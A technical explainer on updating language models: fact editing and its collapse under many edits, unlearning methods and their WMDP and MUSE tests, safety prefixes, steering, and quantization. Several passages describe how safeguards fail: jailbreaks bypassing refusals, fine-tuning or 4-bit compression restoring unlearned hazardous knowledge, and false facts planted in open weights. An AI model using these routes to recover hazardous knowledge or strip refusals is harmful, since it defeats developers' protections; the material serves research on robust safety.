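In the two-dimensional example, suppose AlphaEdit has to protect the key (0.6, 0.8) and the penalty on large changes again has a weight of 1/9. The only free direction is (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the protected key. The edit delivers 85% of the correction to (1, 0) and leaves (0.6, 0.8) untouched, but it shifts the unprotected key (0, 1) by −64% of the correction. A real layer, with 14,336 dimensions, has far more room for edits, but AlphaEdit still protects only the directions it is given.

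After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama-3 8B, using deliberately false statements from the CounterFact dataset, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on edit success and 94.2% on generalization, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. Its locality was 67.9%, well below the unedited model's 89.5%, even though Fang and colleagues prove that the projection leaves protected knowledge unchanged. The proof applies only when the keys have a true null space. AlphaEdit samples 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and treats a direction as free if the sample hardly uses it, so its protection is approximate. Its advantage over MEMIT also depends on the model, since MEMIT reached 98.6% success on GPT-J in the same test.

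### Editors that store or predict the change

*Memory-based* editors leave the original weights unchanged. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) describes one called SERAC, which keeps a list of edits and uses a classifier to decide whether any of them applies to a question. If one does, a second model answers from the most relevant edit. Otherwise the original model answers. An operator can withdraw an edit by deleting it from the list. However, the classifier can misjudge a question, and anyone who runs the open weights without the list gets the old answers.

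A *hypernetwork* editor trains a small auxiliary network to predict good weight changes. Ordinary fine-tuning on one example would change a matrix by a product v uᵀ, where u is the layer's input and v describes how its output should change. The hypernetwork turns these two vectors into two better ones and multiplies them to get the edit. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, it therefore handles 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. MEND and MALMEN work this way, and RLEdit adds training on long sequences of edits. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds another network that picks which layers to change for each fact. HiEdit improved on RLEdit by 8.48% on average while changing half as many layers. The drawback of these methods is that the hypernetwork has to be trained for each model before the first edit.

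### What happens as edits accumulate

In *batch editing*, the editor calculates one change to the weights for a whole list of corrections. But corrections rarely arrive all at once, and in *sequential editing* each change starts from the weights left by the previous one. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) gave early warnings about sequential editing after applying 2,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J one at a time. Locality fell steadily, although the model forgot only about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME.

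*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Llama-3 8B. With one edit per step, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits. The models lost the corrections and much of their ability to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. A single batch of 10,000 edits still worked.

The two-dimensional example shows how the damage starts. After correcting the fact with the key (1, 0), an engineer corrects another with the key (0.6, 0.8). Plain MEMIT protects only the keys in C, which doesn't include the first correction's key, so the second edit shifts the first fact's value by 54% of the change intended for the second. If the engineer adds the first key to C, the unwanted shift falls to about 8%, and the second fact still gets 86% of its intended change. AlphaEdit's Kₚ term protects earlier edits in the same way. It reduces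 the interference but doesn't remove it, so small shifts still add up over thousands of edits.

Liu, Liu and colleagues proved limits on how large the weights can grow after *t* edits. For an editor that ignores earlier edits, the limit rises in proportion to *t*. For one that protects them, the matrix in brackets grows with every edit, so the *t*-th change can be no larger than a constant divided by *t*. The limit on total growth is then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*t*, which grows like the logarithm of *t* and is only about 10 after 10,000 edits. For a batch, the limit doesn't depend on *t*. The proofs assume that the gaps stay bounded, which stops being true as a model starts to fail. In their tests, a version of MEMIT that protected earlier edits worked well until about 6,000 edits, when its weights grew sharply and its scores fell.

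No single number of edits is safe for every model. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited Llama-3 8B in rounds of 100 edits. Its general ability collapsed after 3,000 edits with MEMIT and 8,000 with AlphaEdit. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 20,000 zsRE edits with AlphaEdit, also in groups of 100. Success was still 86% on Llama-3 8B but 0% on Mistral-7B, a model of similar size.

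Some tests can also hide a model's collapse. Most studies count a CounterFact edit as successful if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the original one, so a ruined model can score about 50% by chance. zsRE requires the new answer to be the model's most probable answer. After 10,000 MEMIT edits in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3 8B scored 62% on CounterFact and 0.08% on zsRE.

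### Why the model collapses

Zhang and colleagues explain the collapse through the *singular value decomposition*, which splits a matrix into simple parts. Each part maps one input direction to one output direction, with a strength called its singular value. General ability depends heavily on a few strong parts. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt Llama-3's feed-forward matrices from only the strongest parts, which made up 5% of the total strength, the model kept about 63% of its performance on language-understanding tests.

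Those directions are also fragile. Random changes to the strongest directions did serious harm, while changes of the same size to the weakest did almost none. Over 20 rounds of MEMIT editing, the strong directions gradually turned, and by the end some were almost at right angles to where they had started. Performance fell quickly after the tenth round.

A remedy called REVIVE provides better evidence that the rotation causes the collapse than the fact that both get worse as edits accumulate. It takes the change that an editor proposes, removes every component that reads from or writes to the strong directions, and applies the rest. After 10,000 edits, MEMIT's success rate on zsRE was 83% with REVIVE and 0.08% without it. The editors with REVIVE kept on average 86% of the model's general performance. In one GPT-J layer, the overall size of the weights grew from 106 to 20,947 with MEMIT alone,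 but only to 163 with REVIVE. Even with REVIVE, locality on CounterFact fell from 90% before editing to 62%.

### Keeping long sequences stable

Liu, Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that makes sequential editing equivalent to batch editing. Their program keeps a running total of the keys it has edited and calculates every gap from the original weights, so each new correction produces the same matrix as a single batch of all the corrections so far. On Qwen3-8B, success on zsRE fell only from 94.8% after 1,000 edits to 90.9% after 10,000, and the MMLU score fell from 73.5% to 70.5%. On CounterFact, locality was already only 11.3% after 1,000 edits and fell to 8.8% after 10,000, so a stable model can still give many wrong answers to neighboring questions.

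The equivalence is exact only if the editor changes a single layer or treats each layer separately. Standard MEMIT does neither, because a change in layer 4 alters the keys that reach layer 5. A company with a modest number of corrections can avoid the problem by keeping the original weights and reapplying all its corrections to them in one batch whenever it adds a fact. At the speeds reported in the 2024 study, 2,000 edits would take less than two hours.

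Other editors work better after many earlier edits. Ma and colleagues tested two of them, UltraEdit and RLEdit, on the second half of a sequence of 20,000 edits, either on its own or after the first half. Both did better on the later edits when they had already made the earlier ones. Both use what the paper calls *lifelong normalization*. For each edit, they calculate how a layer's output should change, subtract the average over all edits so far and divide by the spread. A longer history makes the estimates of the average and spread more accurate, which keeps later changes moderate in size and stops them from all pushing the weights in the same direction. MEMIT and AlphaEdit don't use this method, so the finding gives no reason to expect that earlier edits would help them.

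StableEdit, the editor that Ma and colleagues built on this idea, first makes practice edits to calibrate the averages, and these edits can come from a different field. After 20,000 zsRE edits on Llama-3 8B, it reached 90.6% success, slightly more than UltraEdit's 90.1%. Without normalization, StableEdit had almost no effect on Mistral-7B, which scored 39.14% on one test before editing and 39.13% after.

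StableEdit takes 0.1 seconds per edit, so half a million edits would take about 14 hours. After that many edits, Llama-3 8B answered correctly on 72% of the edited facts, up from 25% before editing. That may be acceptable for keeping a general assistant up to date, but not for a company that has promised customers specific corrections.

### Fine-tuning after editing

Companies often fine-tune a model after editing it, for example to teach it a new task. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2026), presented at the KDD data-mining conference in August, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues tested how this affects the edits. They covered 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and fine-tuning method. The main fine-tuning data were common-sense questions unrelated to the edited facts. The table gives success rates for 1,000 zsRE edits. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction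 of the weights separately.

| Model and editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.10% | 84.53% | 85.31% | 98.74% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.31% | 84.74% | 81.70% | 98.98% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.85% | 43.51% | 45.18% | 81.22% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.13% | 54.52% | 55.11% | 24.74% |
| Llama2, MEMIT | 51.38% | 46.52% | 46.00% | 10.22% |
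| Llama2, AlphaEdit | 93.23% | 50.45% | 51.53% | 24.36% |

Fine-tuning made most edits less reliable, and no fine-tuning method preserved them best on every model. On Llama2, LoRA cut AlphaEdit's success rate from 93.23% to 50.45%, and full fine-tuning cut it to 24.36%. But GPT-J kept nearly all of its edits under full fine-tuning, and on GPT2-XL the success rate of MEMIT edits rose by 3.37 points. Cheng and colleagues think that some edits had been interfering with others, and that fine-tuning erased the interfering ones. LoRA did not change the success rate of 10,000 MEMIT edits on Llama2, but only 49% of those edits had worked before fine-tuning.

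When fine-tuning erases an edit, the model doesn't always go back to its old answer. In one case an edit had changed "Paris" to "Philadelphia", but after fine-tuning the model said "London". An engineer looking for lost edits therefore has to check that the model still gives the new answer, not just that it no longer gives the old one. Edits to common words such as "English" or "piano" tended to last longer than edits to rare ones such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi.

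AlphaEdit generally lost more edits than MEMIT. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit's projection places edits in directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without doing worse on its own training data. This doesn't explain how the overwriting happens, because in simple gradient descent the change to W is a combination of the keys that the training text produces, and it should barely affect directions those keys don't use. LoRA can change W in those directions because one of its two added matrices starts with random values. Fine-tuning can also change the layers before W, so that a question no longer produces the key that the editor used.

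Tests on subsets of layers fit the second possibility. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the layers of Llama2 that AlphaEdit had not changed, success on 1,000 CounterFact edits still fell from about 99% to 60.3%. Fine-tuning only the edited layers reduced it to 57.8%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that either choice erases more edits than fine-tuning every layer, but this is doubtful because the 90.55% they use for Llama2 with all layers fine-tuned matches one of their results for GPT2-XL, and their main results for Llama2 are between 49% and 57%.

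Wen and Zhang found that ordinary fine-tuning usually erased edited facts more often than facts from pretraining. Facts edited with ROME and MEMIT were the most fragile in three of the four kinds of fine-tuning they tried. They also edited facts in an early layer of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then fine-tuned only the layers after the fortieth. These edited facts survived as well as the pretrained ones. This method leaves the edited matrix and everything before it unchanged, so the keys stay the same, but only eight layers can learn the new task.

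A company that plans to both edit and fine-tune a model should therefore fine-tune first, or repeat the edits afterwards. However, fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove unwanted edits. GPT-J kept almost all of its edits under full fine-tuning, so a company that downloads and fine-tunes an open model may pass on to its customers a false fact that someone has planted in it.

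## Removing knowledge and curbing harmful output

An edit replaces one answer with another, but for the hazardous biology in the company's model there is no better answer to put in. The company can either remove the knowledge from the model or leave it in the weights and train the model to refuse requests for it. Refusal is easier to achieve, but a user can still reach the knowledge with a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards. With toxic language, the company wants to change what the model writes without removing its knowledge of such language, because a customer assistant may need to recognize an insult in a complaint.

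### The unlearning objective

*Unlearning* is an attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain material. The developer supplies a *forget set*, the material to remove, and usually a *retain set*, material whose knowledge the model must keep. The ideal result is the model that retraining from scratch without the forget set would produce. Researchers do this retraining for small test models and compare the unlearned models with the results.

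Most methods fine-tune the model to minimize a sum of two terms, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give as the most common formulation:

L_forget + α × L_retain

A *loss* is a number that training reduces by adjusting the model's weights. L_forget penalizes the model for any remaining knowledge of the forget set, L_retain penalizes it for getting worse on the retain set, and α sets the balance between them. The model loses general ability if α is too small, but if α is too large, it hardly changes and keeps the unwanted knowledge.

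### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Ordinary training minimizes −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. *Gradient ascent* instead minimizes log p on the forget set, so each step makes the unwanted text less probable. It requires no other data and can change every weight.

Gradient ascent lowers log p, which has no minimum, so the training has no natural stopping point. A model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each possible token, and log p changes with the right token's score at a rate of 1 − p. That rate is 0.1 when p is 0.9, and it rises to 0.999 when p has fallen to 0.001. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on text that the model has already unlearned, and it damages other knowledge too. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, observed this on TOFU, a test that uses invented biographies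 of 200 fictitious authors. The model's general ability quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

*Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set as a counterweight:

log p (forget set) + α × (−log p) (retain set)

This slows the damage, but it protects only knowledge that resembles the retain set. A variant keeps the model's full next-token distribution on the retain set close to the original model's, but it tends to leave too much of the forget set in place.

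### Negative preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, described earlier, trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) keeps only the worse answers, which are the texts in the forget set. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to such a text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

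where β is a setting, often 0.1. This loss cannot fall below zero. Each text also receives the gradient-ascent push multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods agree. When the text has become 1,000 times less probable, the multiplier is 0.67. At 3.5 billion times less probable it is 0.2. Such factors are normal, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 20 tokens becomes a third as likely, the answer becomes 3.5 billion times less likely.

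Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that NPO moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On TOFU, NPO combined with training on the retain set gave the first reasonable results for forgetting half of the authors, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth. On real news articles, however, NPO alone still collapsed, as gradient ascent did.

### RMU

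*RMU*, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the model's activations instead of its output probabilities. The developer picks one layer and, before training, draws a random direction u. The loss is

‖h(forget text) − c × u‖² + α × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

where h stands for the activations at that layer in the model under training, h₀ for those in the original model, and c for a chosen length. The first term pulls the activations for every hazardous passage toward the same meaningless point, and the second holds the activations for harmless text where they were. As *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes, the developer also chooses which layers' weights to train, so the change can be narrow or broad.

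After training, when a user asks about a dangerous virus, the model's later layers receive input they cannot use. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, show that this lowers the model's confidence in each next token and leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU works less well when the developer applies it to middle or later layers. Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, works in most layers. It sets the length of the target in proportion to the length of the original activations, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains.

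RMU comes from the team that made the WMDP test. An early version of their paper, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), describes a forerunner called CUT, which pushed activations from "expert" toward "novice" instead of in a random direction. CUT cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The model's average MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores in two subjects, virology and computer security, dropped sharply. The retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles, which did not indicate where introductory virology ends and dangerous virology begins.

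### What WMDP and MUSE measure

WMDP now has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). Academics and consultants wrote the original set at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover knowledge that precedes dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it, and none should directly help someone make a weapon. To check whether the questions work as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. The models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. A model with a high WMDP score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

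WMDP suits requests to remove a whole field of knowledge, while *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) suits requests from the owners of particular texts. MUSE has six criteria. The model should not recite the texts, answer questions about them or reveal that it was trained on them. It should keep its other knowledge, and the method should cope with large requests and with several requests in a row. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-weight models on BBC news articles or Harry Potter books, then tried to remove part of the material. They also trained comparison models without that part.

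The table gives their results for news. The first three columns show how much the model's text overlaps with the reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Recites forgotten articles | Answers questions on forgotten articles | Answers questions on retained articles | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8% |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0% |
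| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.2% |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1% |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.4% |
| NPO with retain-set training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8% |

Used alone, gradient ascent and NPO erased the knowledge the models were meant to keep along with the knowledge they were meant to forget. Lee and colleagues checked the models once per pass through the forget set and stopped at the first pass in which the retained-knowledge score fell below 55.0. Both models' scores therefore dropped from at least 55.0 to zero within a single pass. More frequent checks might have found a better point to stop, but the window would have been short.

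NPO with retain-set training nearly stopped the recitation but left most of the knowledge. That would help somewhat with song lyrics, where the complaint is about the wording, but it would be useless for hazardous biology, where the knowledge itself is the danger.

The last column comes from an attack that tries to tell forgotten articles from articles the model never saw. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the retrained model's score was 0.47. Leakage is the percentage difference from 0.47, so gradient difference's leakage of 108.1% corresponds to a score of about 0.98. The method made the forgotten articles abnormally improbable, which let the attack distinguish them almost perfectly. A patient who asks a clinic to remove a record from its model would not want the removal to reveal that the record had been there.

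Privacy law gives a developer about a month to act on a removal request, so the developer cannot hold requests for one large batch and may have to update the model repeatedly. When Lee and colleagues removed four sets of news articles one after another, the models generally lost more with each round of the knowledge they were meant to keep.

Newer methods have eased the conflict between forgetting some data and retaining the rest, but it remains. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, train only the layers that respond strongly to the forget set and weakly to the retain set. On Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, their method with gradient ascent reduced a memorization score from 58 to 29.6, while a utility score fell from 29 to 24.2. Another method, SURE, reduced memorization further, to 20.8, but utility fell to 19.8. Ranjan and colleagues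 do not claim that their method guarantees erasure.

### Why chance-level answers do not prove removal

A model that scores 25% on WMDP, a four-choice test, does no better than guessing. It may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge but be unable to use it in its answers. The second explanation is plausible for RMU, because its loss rewards disrupted activations and has no term that measures whether facts were removed.

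To look for hidden knowledge in models treated with CUT, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to pick the right answers. It did only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak also failed after 2,500 steps, although it broke the original model in under 50. These are useful checks, but the jailbreak test used only one question from each field, and a simple classifier can miss knowledge that a network stores in a more complicated form.

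Later work on RMU is less reassuring. The LessWrong post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* concludes that much of the method's effect is to make the model incoherent on hazardous topics, and that a good deal of the knowledge remains. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes standard RMU's changes as easy to reverse. Routine compression can also bring knowledge back. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, with protection for the retain set, kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average at full precision and 83% after compression to 4 bits.

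The retrained model in MUSE gives a better standard than the lowest possible score. It never saw the forgotten articles but still scored 33.1 on questions about them, because general knowledge of the news is enough to answer some of them. A model that scores zero is therefore damaged and does not resemble one that never learned the material. The company has no retrained model to compare with for hazardous biology, so it can only try hard to remove the knowledge.

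### Steering behavior with a learned prefix

A developer who only wants to change behavior can leave the weights alone. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) propose *safety policy patching*, which puts a learned prefix in front of every prompt. The prefix is 50 lists of numbers, each as long as the list the model uses to represent one token (a word or part of a word). LLaMA-2 7B uses 4,096 numbers per token, so the prefix has 204,800 numbers, equal to about 0.003% of the number of weights in the model.

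Training the prefix requires only text from a safer reference model. The prefix first learns to make the original model imitate the reference model's answers. It then learns from pairs of answers in which the reference model's is treated as better than the original model's. A filter discards pairs where the two answers are about equally safe or the "better" one is itself harmful. For toxicity, training used 1,079 examples and took about 1.7 hours on a graphics card.

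Arif and colleagues tested toxicity, gender bias and refusal separately. The toxic rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. They measured bias by counting sentences that contain a gendered word such as "he" or "she", and tested refusal with 320 harmful requests.

| Test and model | Original | With a written instruction | With the prefix | Safer reference |
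|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic rate, LLaMA-2 7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Toxic rate, Llama-3 8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic rate, Aya-23 8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Gendered sentences, LLaMA-2 7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| Gendered sentences, Vicuna-13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe answers, Llama-3 8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe answers, Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |

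The prefix did far better than a written instruction such as "Generate safe responses." However, it is uncertain how much the prefix reduces toxicity. In another experiment in the same paper, also with 25 continuations per prompt, LLaMA-2 with the toxicity prefix had a toxic rate of 43%, not 12.5%.

The bias result is weaker than it looks. The prefix removed gendered words from Vicuna-13B's text but hardly changed the model's underlying preference between male and female words, which went from 0.45 to 0.43 on a scale where 0 means balance. A model can avoid "he" and "she" by describing everyone in the same bland terms. In the printed examples from Vicuna-7B, the patched model described a friend who likes gray and a friend who likes collecting in almost the same words, as social, outgoing and eager to learn new things.

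The perfect refusal scores also warrant caution. Arif and colleagues had first fine-tuned the original models to be compliant, and they used the same classifier to select the training pairs and judge the results. A rate of 0% also doesn't measure how many harmless requests the model now refuses.

Scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell by only 0.6 points on LLaMA-2 and 0.1 on Llama-3, but by 5.4 on Aya-23. The prefix slowed LLaMA-2 by 2.5%, while a LoRA adapter slowed it by 24% and reduced toxicity slightly more. Like the list in a memory-based editor, the prefix has no effect when someone runs the open weights without it.

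### Several prefixes at once

Arif and colleagues' experiments with several patches on LLaMA-2 don't support their claim that the patches are composable and that joining them end to end combines several specialists. They tried averaging separately trained prefixes, stacking a new prefix on top of a frozen earlier one, and training a single prefix on one problem after another. For the stacked and successively trained versions in the two-problem rows below, they mixed toxicity examples into the bias training to help retain the effect of the earlier toxicity training.

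| Patches | Toxic rate | Gendered sentences | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% | 10% |
| Toxicity alone | 43% | 70% | not tested |
| Toxicity and bias, averaged | 100% | 60% | not tested |
| Toxicity, then bias, stacked | 83% | 15% | not tested |
| Toxicity, then bias, one prefix | 58% | 3% | not tested |
| Toxicity, bias, refusal, averaged | 99% | 56% | 8% |
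| Toxicity, bias, refusal, stacked | 93% | 22% | 100% |
| Toxicity, bias, refusal, one prefix | 85% | 18% | 94% |

Averaging the prefixes eliminated every gain. Training one prefix on toxicity and then bias was a tolerable compromise. Adding refusal as a third step worked for refusal but undid most of the progress on toxicity, which lost more than bias did. Every sequence began with toxicity, so it is unclear whether toxicity lost the most because it came first or because its gains are fragile. The model's weights never changed, so patches can interfere without modifying the same weights, because they affect the same output.

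### Activation steering

*Activation steering* intervenes later than a prefix, while the model is computing its answer. In a common version, contrastive activation addition, an engineer collects pairs of a wanted and an unwanted answer and records the activations for each at a chosen layer. The average difference between them is the *steering vector*, v. During every later conversation, the program adds a multiple of it to the activations at that layer:

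new activations = old activations + m × v

Like a steering vector, RMU pushes activations in a chosen direction. RMU trains the weights so that this happens only on hazardous text, whereas a steering vector leaves the weights unchanged and normally acts on every prompt.

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) compared steering with prompting and LoRA adapters on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. Manev tried to make the model answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian, a task unrelated to harm. Some questions, such as what nationality a person with two passports has, have more than one defensible answer, and a model often favors a different one in each language.

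Each method moved the answers in the desired direction in at least eight of nine test settings. The adapters disturbed ordinary facts that needed no correction the least, prompting disturbed them only mildly, and steering disturbed them by far the most. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector made the model's answers worse on 182 ordinary subjects and better on 36, while the Spanish vector made them worse on 234 and better on 58. Steering had these effects even though Manev had searched all 48 layers and 15 strengths for the best combination.

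Steering is easy to reverse, but it may disrupt ordinary answers because a fixed vector also acts on questions unrelated to the problem. An adapter changes the computation permanently but learns when to act. The evidence comes from one model and three languages, and a vector against toxic language might behave differently. A company that tries one should test ordinary answers with the vector switched on.

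### Whether safety training lasts

Later training may remove the refusals that a developer has trained into a model's weights, just as it may remove edited facts. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reviews earlier studies of chatbots, which found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals, though less. Fine-tuning an assistant on an ordinary customer-service dataset could therefore make it more likely to help with a dangerous request.

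Plaut's own experiments, first published in March 2026, had a different outcome. They involved *agents*, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or medical records. On the ToolEmu test, a second model simulates the tools for 144 tasks and a third scores the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Plaut trained four open models with LoRA and direct preference optimization, first for safety and then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain remained:

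persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

Plaut found that on average 84% of the gain from safety training persisted after subsequent helpfulness training. The average was the same at both training strengths tested, with individual models ranging from 64% to about 100%. As an example of the calculation, if helpfulness training alone gave a safety score of 1.0, safety training alone 2.5, and safety training followed by helpfulness training 2.26, persistence would be 1.26 / 1.5, or 84%. When safety training came second, hardly any of the earlier helpfulness gain survived.

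These findings are compatible with the chatbot studies because the two define safety differently. For the chatbots, it meant refusing harmful requests. Most ToolEmu requests are legitimate but dangerous if carried out carelessly. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes medicine without saying how large. The untrained agent guessed a dose and entered it in the record, while the safety-trained agent asked for the dose. Asking is cautious but also fairly helpful, so later helpfulness training should be less likely to remove it than to remove a refusal, which doesn't help the user. Plaut suggests a similar explanation, that agent safety and helpfulness overlap.

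The starting points also differed. Developers had already trained the chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning eroded those refusals. The agents initially scored poorly on safety, so Plaut had to train them to behave safely before training them to be helpful. Both stages used the same kind of tasks, whereas the chatbot studies usually fine-tuned models on material unlike the original safety training.

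Plaut has not ruled out another explanation, that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much. It raised helpfulness and lowered safety slightly, but these changes were small compared with those from the safety training. The study also covers only one test, one training method and models of at most 14 billion weights. If the company's assistant only answers questions, the chatbot findings are more relevant, and the company should repeat its refusal tests after any fine-tuning. If the assistant can also issue refunds or change customer records, those tests won't detect the careless actions that ToolEmu was designed to detect.

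## Compressing a model and what compression changes

Compression reduces the memory or computation a model needs. It counts as an update because it changes one property of a finished model, its size or speed. It alters far more weights than the company's 50 corrections do, but it should not change any answers. A developer may therefore see no reason to repeat the safety tests.

### Memory and speed

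The company's 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes when stored in 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes in 4 bits each. Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because they also store a few numbers for each group of weights. A 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every 64 weights add half a bit per weight, which brings the 4-bit total to 4.5 gigabytes. With groups of 32, the total is 5 gigabytes. Running the model takes additional memory for the conversation.

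A smaller model also answers faster. For each new token, the chip has to read all the weights from memory, and for a single user this takes longer than the arithmetic. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reported speedups of about 3.25 times on a high-end Nvidia chip and 4.5 times on a cheaper one, even though the multiplications were no faster.

Setting half of a model's weights to zero saves less than half the memory, because a file that leaves out the zeros must also record where the remaining weights belong. At one bit per position, this record takes up 1 gigabyte for a model with 8 billion weights. Removing half the weights therefore shrinks a 16-bit version of the model from 16 gigabytes to 9, and a 4-bit version from 4 gigabytes to 3. Nvidia's chips can also use the zeros to speed up the arithmetic, but only if the zeros follow a regular pattern, such as the *2:4 pattern*,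 in which at most two of every four neighboring weights are nonzero.

### Rounding weights to a grid

*Quantization* stores each weight as a small whole number, and many weights share a step size s. The rule for rounding a weight w is

Q(w) = s × round(w / s)

With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.37 rounds to 0.4, the nearest multiple of the step. The error is 0.03, and no rounding error can exceed half a step, which is 0.05 here. Rounding can erase small differences between weights, since 0.37 and 0.39 both become 0.4.

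The largest weight in a group usually determines the step. *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) defines the step s for b bits as the largest absolute weight divided by 2^(b−1) − 1. For 4 bits the divisor is 7, so a group whose largest absolute weight is 0.7 has a step of 0.1 and 15 possible values, from −0.7 to 0.7. For 8 bits the divisor is 127, and the same group has a step of about 0.0055.

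One unusually large weight makes the grid coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight were 2.1, the step would be 0.3, so 0.37 would become 0.3 and 0.12 would become zero. Smaller groups confine this loss of precision to fewer weights but require storing more step sizes.

### How GPTQ and AWQ reduce the damage

Rounding each weight to the nearest grid point keeps the error in each weight small, but the model's behavior depends on the error in each layer's output. GPTQ runs a small sample of text through the model, records the inputs X to a layer with weights W, and looks for rounded weights Ŵ that keep the output error ‖WX − ŴX‖² small.

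GPTQ rounds the weights in a row one after another and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. Suppose the weights 0.37 and 0.26 always receive nearly the same input, so that only their sum, 0.63, matters. Rounding them separately gives 0.4 and 0.3, and the sum is 0.07 too high. GPTQ rounds 0.37 to 0.4, subtracts the extra 0.03 from the other weight, and rounds the resulting 0.23 to 0.2, which makes the sum 0.6, or 0.03 too low.

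In general, after rounding weight q, GPTQ changes the remaining weights by

δ = −(w_q − Q(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq × (column q of H⁻¹)

where H = 2XXᵀ records which inputs tend to occur together. MEMIT's matrix C is the same kind of summary. Both methods use it to make their changes where ordinary text will notice them least.

An earlier method searched each row for the best weight to round next and needed a separate inverse for every row. Frantar and colleagues found that rounding in a fixed order works almost as well and lets all rows share one inverse. Their method, GPTQ, can quantize a model with 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits in about four hours on a single chip. It is still a standard baseline, for example in *G²PTQ* (September 2026), a paper on improving quantization after training.

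AWQ protects the weights whose rounding would do the most harm. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, to 3 bits. This raised its *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, from 10.86 to 23.54 (lower is better). They then kept 1% of the *channels* at 16 bits, a channel being all the weights that multiply one input. Perplexity fell to 11.39 when they chose the channels with the largest inputs, but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights. Choosing channels at random gave 24.23.

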